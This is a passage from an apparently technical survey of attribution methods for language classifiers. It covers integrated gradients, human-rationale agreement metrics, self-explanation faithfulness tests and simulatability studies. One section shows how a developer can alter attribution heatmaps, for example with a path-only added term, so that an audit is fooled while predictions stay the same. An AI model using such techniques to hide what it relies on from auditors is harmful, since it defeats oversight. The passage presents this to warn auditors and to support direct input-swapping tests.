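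Attribution methods can still be reliable for some narrower questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. Attribution scores are also reliable if the model is linear. If the question is how the output would change if the baseline replaced the input, completeness gives the exact total effect.

For most other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. To learn whether a classifier depends on the name "charles", a user can replace it with 50 other names and see how much the output varies. This takes 51 runs, about as many as integrated gradients with 50 steps, and the answer needs no interpretation.

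Integrated gradients did better than guessing in tests with planted tokens in LSTMs. These results are consistent with the theorem, because they concern particular trained models and only whether a token is present.

### Changing the scores without changing the predictions

A developer can exploit the same freedom on purpose. The plain gradient is easy to distort. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(100{,}000\,x)$ to a model's output changes the output by at most 0.001 but can change the slope by up to 100.

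This trick has little effect on integrated gradients, because the exact integral of the added slope is never more than 0.002. A sum with too few steps could still be far from the exact integral, but the completeness check would usually reveal the error.

The blends along the path are a greater weakness, because no real text ever passes through them. Take the composing model and add a term:

$$f = g - 2ng + 3(n^2 g - n g^2)$$

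The new term is 0 whenever $n$ and $g$ are each 0 or 1, so the model gives the same output as before for every real combination of the two words. Along the path, where both equal $\alpha$, the term adds $3\alpha^2$ to the slope for "not" and subtracts $3\alpha^2$ from the slope for "good". Averaged over the path, these changes are 1 and −1, so the attribution for "not" goes from −1 to 0 and the attribution for "good" goes from 0 to −1.

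The heatmap now attributes the negative output entirely to "good" and shows no effect of "not". The scores still add up to −1, so they pass the completeness check. Replacing the 3 with other numbers can divide the total in any other way. Occlusion and Shapley values would not change, because they use only texts in which each word is fully present or fully absent. In a real network, a developer could try to get the same effect by training on blended embeddings, without changing the outputs for real text.

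Similar attempts with attention weights have had conflicting results. According to Madsen and colleagues, Wiegreffe and Pinter found in 2019 that they could not change a model's attention much without hurting its performance, while Pruthi and colleagues succeeded in 2020. Madsen and colleagues object that a model trained to deceive is no longer the model under study. This objection is fair if the question is whether explanations of ordinary models are faithful, but it doesn't help someone who receives a model from a developer with something to hide.

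### Uses that the tests support

The best-supported use of attributions is to find suspicious words and then test each one directly. Shilpika and colleagues give an example with their own scores. They gave Llama-3.2 1B a prompt that began with the label "Passage" and asked when the Cassini spacecraft was launched. The reply contained the right year but was muddled. The tokenizer had split the label into "Pass" and "age", and "age" had a negative score, which meant that the model assigned its reply a higher probability with other tokens in that position. One likely alternative was "entence". When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model answered clearly, "The answer is 1997". Integrated gradients can be used to find candidates in the same way, and testing a wrong one takes only a few extra runs.

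Choosing a method for a particular model is harder because rankings change with the model, task and filler. Someone who wants to find shortcuts in a classifier can plant a few in a copy of the training data, train a second classifier on that copy and check which method and baseline reveal them. Published rankings are a poor substitute for this test, particularly those based on BERT and film reviews.

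The tests do not support reading the scores as facts about the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists integrated gradients among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables, which are inputs with no statistical link to the label. Suppose talkative reviewers use more words of praise and more filler words such as "well", whatever they think of the film. A good classifier might subtract the number of filler words from the number of praise words to correct for talkativeness. For a review with four praise words and three fillers, integrated gradients with an empty baseline gives the praise words a total of +4 and the fillers −3. Both scores are faithful to the classifier, but a reader who concluded that reviews with many filler words are more negative than others would be wrong.

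Attribution scores are even weaker evidence in an audit, where the developer controls the model and may want to hide what it relies on. The developer can alter the scores without changing any prediction. To check whether a hiring model uses applicants' names, an auditor can instead change the names and compare the outputs. The developer cannot hide a name's effect from this test without changing the model's predictions.

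## Human rationales and models' own highlights

Many studies compare attribution scores with words that people highlighted as the reason for a label, instead of altering the input and rerunning the model. Others have a language model name the important words itself. Readers can easily judge both kinds of highlights, but a person's highlights contain no information about the model, and the words a model lists may differ from those it used to reach its answer.

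### How researchers collect and compare highlights

To build a rationale dataset, researchers show people a text and ask them to mark the words that support its label. The researchers usually supply the label, but Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, let annotators choose it because people often explain someone else's choice incorrectly. For reviews, they asked annotators to mark "supporting evidence". For common-sense questions, they asked annotators to mark each word whose removal would make them less confident in their answer, which is occlusion except that the annotators only imagine removing the word.

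Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* that such highlights explain a decision after the fact and don't record how anyone reached it. They compared highlights on film reviews with eye-tracking data. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, readers' gaze matched the highlights at only 0.31, while the top-scoring words from an attribution method applied to RoBERTa matched them at 0.46.

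To compare attribution scores with highlights, researchers first turn the scores into a set of words, usually by taking the same number of top-scoring words as people marked. Suppose a person marks "plot is a mess" in "The acting is superb, but the plot is a mess", and the four top-scoring words are "mess", "but", "superb" and "plot". The two sets share two words, "plot" and "mess".

- **Token-level F1** combines precision $P$, the share of the method's words that the person also marked, with recall $R$, the share of the person's words that the method found. The formula is $2PR/(P+R)$. Here both shares are 2/4, so the result is 0.5.
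- **Intersection over union** divides the shared words by all the words that either side marked, which gives 2/6. A common summary counts a text as a match only if this ratio is at least 0.5, so this text would count as a miss.
- **Cohen's kappa** corrects for chance. It is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The two sides agree on six of the ten words, and chance alone would give 5.2, so kappa is 0.17.

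An F1 of 0.5 looks respectable, but four words picked at random would average 0.4 on this sentence.

All three measures test plausibility, because the people who marked the words knew nothing about the model. If a classifier reaches the right label by relying on planted tokens, a faithful explanation would highlight those tokens and share no words with the human highlights. Conversely, a program that marked every word found in a sentiment dictionary would agree well with people, whichever classifier it was supposed to explain.

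Agreement also depends on how well the model has learned the task. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned three open models on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and repeatedly computed gradient times input during training. Agreement with human highlights rose with accuracy, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.97. The attribution method stayed the same, so the change came from the models.

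### Whose highlights?

People disagree about which words matter. Jakobsen and colleagues collected 7,458 annotations from 744 people on three datasets: film reviews (SST2), customer reviews (DynaSent) and multiple-choice questions about common sense (CoS-E). They recruited six groups of equal size, dividing Black, Latino and White annotators into those under 36 and those over 37.

People who choose different labels will naturally mark different words, as with the disputed "but" sentences. The study therefore compared highlights only on texts that all six groups had labelled the same way, which left 152 to 209 texts per dataset. White annotators' highlights were the most similar to those of other groups, and young Black annotators' were the least similar, mainly on the reviews. Agreement was lowest on the common-sense questions. For example, when asked where you would find people standing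 in a line outside, two people could both answer "bus depot", yet one could reasonably mark "people standing" and the other "a line outside".

The group differences are averages over many texts, since each text had only one annotator from each group. Jakobsen and colleagues also excluded people whose stated ethnicity didn't match their recruitment profile. Many of those excluded were Latino participants who described themselves as White, so the remaining groups are more clear-cut than they are in the population.

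The study then fine-tuned 16 transformer models and extracted their highlights with two methods other than integrated gradients. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the output, dividing it among the inputs one layer at a time. On the reviews, the models' highlights generally matched those of older annotators better than those of younger ones, except among white annotators on SST2.

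Jakobsen and colleagues found that larger models predicted the labels better but tended to agree less with human highlights. Agreement fell with model size on all three datasets when they used attention rollout. When they used relevance propagation, the decline was significant only on DynaSent, and agreement rose with size on CoS-E. Because the trend can reverse with the attribution method, it is weak evidence that larger models rely on less human-like clues.

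A bigger problem is that overall agreement was close to chance. With relevance propagation, token-level F1 averaged 0.29 over the 16 models. The annotators and the method each marked about 30% of the words, so random marking would also have scored about 0.3. The gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. When agreement is this close to chance, such small differences are weak evidence of whose reasoning a model resembles.

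### When masking works but the highlights don't match

An attribution method can pick out words that strongly affect a model and still miss words that a reader would expect. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) report such a case for integrated gradients. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to detect hateful posts, fake news and sentiment. Their own method, also called DMDINTEL, finds the dominant patterns in how a model's internal vectors change from token to token and scores each token by its contribution to those patterns.

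The reference highlights came mostly from GPT-4.1, which ranked up to 20 important words in each text. Two people ranked 100 texts per dataset as a check. On hateful posts, the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.62 between the two people's rankings and 0.54 between people's rankings and GPT-4.1's. The hate-speech dataset, HateXplain, already comes with human highlights, which would have been a more direct reference.

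The table gives the results on hateful posts. Recall is the share of GPT-4.1's words that appear among a method's ten top-scoring tokens. The accuracy drop comes from masking the top-scoring tokens.

| Model | Recall, integrated gradients | Recall, DMDINTEL | Accuracy drop, integrated gradients (%) | Accuracy drop, DMDINTEL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 50.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 57.0 | 44.3 |
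| Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 34.8 | 44.5 |

Integrated gradients missed about 40% of the listed words, yet masking the tokens it picked cut accuracy by a third to more than a half. These results can both be true because recall measures how many of the listed words a method finds, while masking measures how much the classifier depends on the tokens the method picks. Suppose a reader would list a slur and four other insults in a post, but a classifier flags the post because of the slur alone. A method that finds only the slur has a recall of one in five, but it does very well on the masking test because masking the slur changes the label.

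Joshi and colleagues give a similar explanation, saying that integrated gradients concentrates on a few toxic keywords and overlooks words whose importance depends on context. Their figures support this only weakly. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find dominant patterns, also had a recall of 0.60 on Llama-3.2, and masking the tokens it selected cut accuracy by 56.9%. The differences in recall are also small, given that ten random tokens from a 20-token post would include half of the listed words on average.

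For one abusive message, GPT-4.1 listed five words. The list from integrated gradients contained three of them for Llama-3.2 and all five for Qwen3. If the two models rely on different words, each list could be faithful to its model, but only one could match GPT-4.1's fixed reference list perfectly.

### Can a model learn from human highlights?

If people's highlights contain the evidence for a label, pointing a model to them during training might help it learn. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested this on 14 tasks built from six datasets, including detecting hate speech, recognising arguments and deciding whether a sentence mentions a person. They trained four models with 110 to 160 million parameters three times each per task. An extra term in the training objective pushed the attention weights in the last layer towards the highlighted tokens.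 At test time the models received only the plain text.

| Model | Tasks with a better average F1 | Of these, tasks with a consistent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 |

Highlights helped consistently in 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task, though three training runs are few for judging consistency. The most useful gain was in recognising arguments, where BERT's F1 score rose by 14% on topics absent from its training data but by only 1% on familiar topics. Human highlights may have led it to rely less on vocabulary tied to particular topics.

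Kamp and colleagues expected the highlights with the best (lowest) sufficiency values to help most. For BERT, lower values were associated with larger gains across datasets, but the correlation was only −0.49 and not significant. For the other models, the relationship was weak at most.

For individual texts, Kamp and colleagues often found the reverse of what they expected. The models tended to be right on texts with high sufficiency values, where the highlights alone were not enough. They conclude that sufficiency mainly measures the influence of the surrounding words. But some of the pattern follows from arithmetic. The measure is again $f(x) - f(r)$, here with the probability of the correct label as $f$. A value of 0.9 requires $f(x)$ to be at least 0.9, which makes the prediction correct, while a value of −0.9 requires $f(x)$ to be at most 0.1, which makes it wrong. Extreme values would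 therefore separate right from wrong predictions even if the highlights were random.

Kamp and colleagues also used the hate-speech data to test the effect of annotator disagreement. They made one version with every word any annotator had marked and another with only the words all of them had marked. The larger set mostly helped more. It gave Pythia and ModernBERT their biggest gains on any task, while the unanimous set gave BERT its worst result. The disputed words evidently contained useful information, which is a reason not to discard them as noise.

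### Asking a model for its own highlights

Chatbot users can simply ask which words were important. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, designed an early test of the answers:

1. Ask the model to classify a text, with "unknown" as one of the allowed answers.
2. Ask it to list the most important words, such that nobody could determine the label without them.
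3. Replace those words in the text with a marker for redacted content.
4. Start a new session and ask the model to classify the redacted text.

The list passes if the model can no longer classify the text. The new session prevents the model from taking its answer from the earlier conversation. The test needs no probabilities or gradients, so it works on models that users can reach only through a company's interface.

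Madsen and colleagues applied it to five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Llama 2 70B, the largest, did well on simple artificial questions and on deciding whether one text follows from another, but poorly on film reviews. Mistral 7B, a tenth the size, did far better on the reviews than any other model. Rewording the request made little difference for Llama 2 70B. Because faithfulness varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation, Madsen and colleagues conclude that users shouldn't trust such explanations in general.

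These models are now old, but the test is still hard to interpret. A model may fail because of the prompt. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, a model could also pass without any access to its own workings if it imitated people well enough at both classifying and explaining. The request in step 2 also favours a complete list of the evidence. When evidence is redundant, as in the retraining test, a list that faithfully names the one word the model used will fail if another word still reveals the label.

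*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. A single pass or failure is therefore weak evidence, and it would be better to repeat the test and report the pass rate. Asking for an explanation can also make the model's predictions worse, so the answer it explains may differ from the one it would have given if it hadn't been asked to explain.

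### Own highlights compared with attributions

Comparisons between models' own highlights and gradient-based attributions have reached opposite conclusions. Fayyaz and colleagues masked the words each method selected, counted how often the predicted label changed, and found attributions more faithful. Before fine-tuning, this test was useless on two of their three datasets because Llama 2 and Mistral gave some labels so often that masking every word changed fewer than 2% of their predictions. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that this explains the mixed results of earlier studies, which had used models without fine-tuning.

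The table gives the share of predictions that changed after fine-tuning, on the sentence pairs of e-SNLI.

| Words masked | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 2 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own highlights | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 |
| Highest plain gradient | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| Highest gradient times input | 41.3 | 46.0 | 46.0 |
| Human highlights | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Random words | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 |

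For two of the models, masking their own highlights had less effect than masking random words. One likely reason is that the models sometimes listed too few words, or words that weren't in the text, which left less to mask. Fine-tuning may also have made them worse at following the request. For Llama 3, agreement between its own highlights and people's fell from an F1 of 43 to 30 on this task. The comparison therefore partly measures how well the models follow instructions.

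Masking the human highlights changed at least as many predictions as the best attribution method did in eight of the nine combinations of three datasets and three models. This is the more surprising result, because the annotators had never seen these models. The highlights did so well because they contain the evidence for the task, and the models had learned the task. A high score on this test therefore doesn't prove that an explanation draws on anything specific to the model.

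Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, came to the opposite conclusion with four models that they did not fine-tune. Agreement between the models' highlights and people's, measured by kappa, depended heavily on the text. It was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on short English film reviews, between 0.12 and 0.48 on long news articles about forced labour, and between 0.12 and 0.24 on claims about climate change. Agreement among people on the climate claims was only 0.36, so the task itself accounted for much of the difficulty.

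To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked words and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. On the reviews and news articles, masking the models' own highlights lowered it faster than masking the words chosen by relevance propagation or gradient times input. But the test gave the highlights a large advantage. The models had marked words without ranking them, so Brandl and Eberle ranked them by repeatedly choosing the words whose removal most lowered the preference, which is what the test measures, while the attribution methods used their own rankings. When they masked the highlighted words in random order, the effect was less pronounced and the sharp early drop disappeared.

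As in the study of Llama-2 and sarcasm, one problem with the attributions was that many of the highest scores went to the marker that opens the input and to other formatting tokens. In the news articles, high scores also went to words such as "Reuters" and "CNN". Brandl and Eberle treat these as structural features, but a classifier could have learned to associate a news agency with a type of story. Replacing "Reuters" with another agency's name would show whether it had.

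Neither study tested integrated gradients, and together they don't settle which kind of highlight is more faithful. A fairer comparison would mask the same number of words for both, exclude formatting tokens and rank both sets in the same way.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats utility as a third quality of explanations, besides faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps people achieve a goal, such as predicting what the model will do next.

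In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used this goal to compare attributions with explanations that models write themselves. They gave GPT-5-mini a passage, a question about it and the answer from a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini then had to predict that model's answer to a different question about the passage, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. They used 1,204 pairs of questions. Because the predictor was a language model, the results don't show what would help a person.

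The attributions came from a method that changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. Hong and Roth turned them into statements such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the highest-scoring sentences from the passage. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
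|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Naming the top token produced no gain, and naming the top two produced almost none. An isolated word, such as a date, doesn't show how the model will treat another question. Naming whole sentences helped far more, and listing three instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Rewriting the attributions in more fluent English removed most of the benefit.

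Step-by-step reasoning may produce large gains partly because it can reveal the right answer as well as the model's habits. Hong and Roth tested this by giving the predictor one model's reasoning and asking it to predict a different model's responses. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points for predictions of Llama and an average of 18.2 points for predictions of the other two models, so about three quarters of the gain came from information about the passage and questions. In one example, the follow-up question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning already states that the passage doesn't mention this office, which strongly suggests that the model will decline to answer.

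They also trained smaller models to imitate the original ones, with and without explanations in the training data. Only step-by-step reasoning helped consistently. The benefits of highlighted sentences mostly did not carry over, so those sentences may help a predictor with a given passage without teaching it how the model behaves in general.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives further evidence that models' own explanations contain usable information. The explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and those from the best models corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Weak models tended to give less helpful explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations were not reliably more helpful.

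Evidence from people asked to predict a model's output is less encouraging. Token scores helped Yin and Neubig's students only slightly. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which people found models' explanations convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped people predict the model. People can also rely on general knowledge instead of the explanation. Hong and Roth's exchange of explanations between models would help here too, because if another model's explanation helps people just as much, the explanations have taught them about the text rather than the model.
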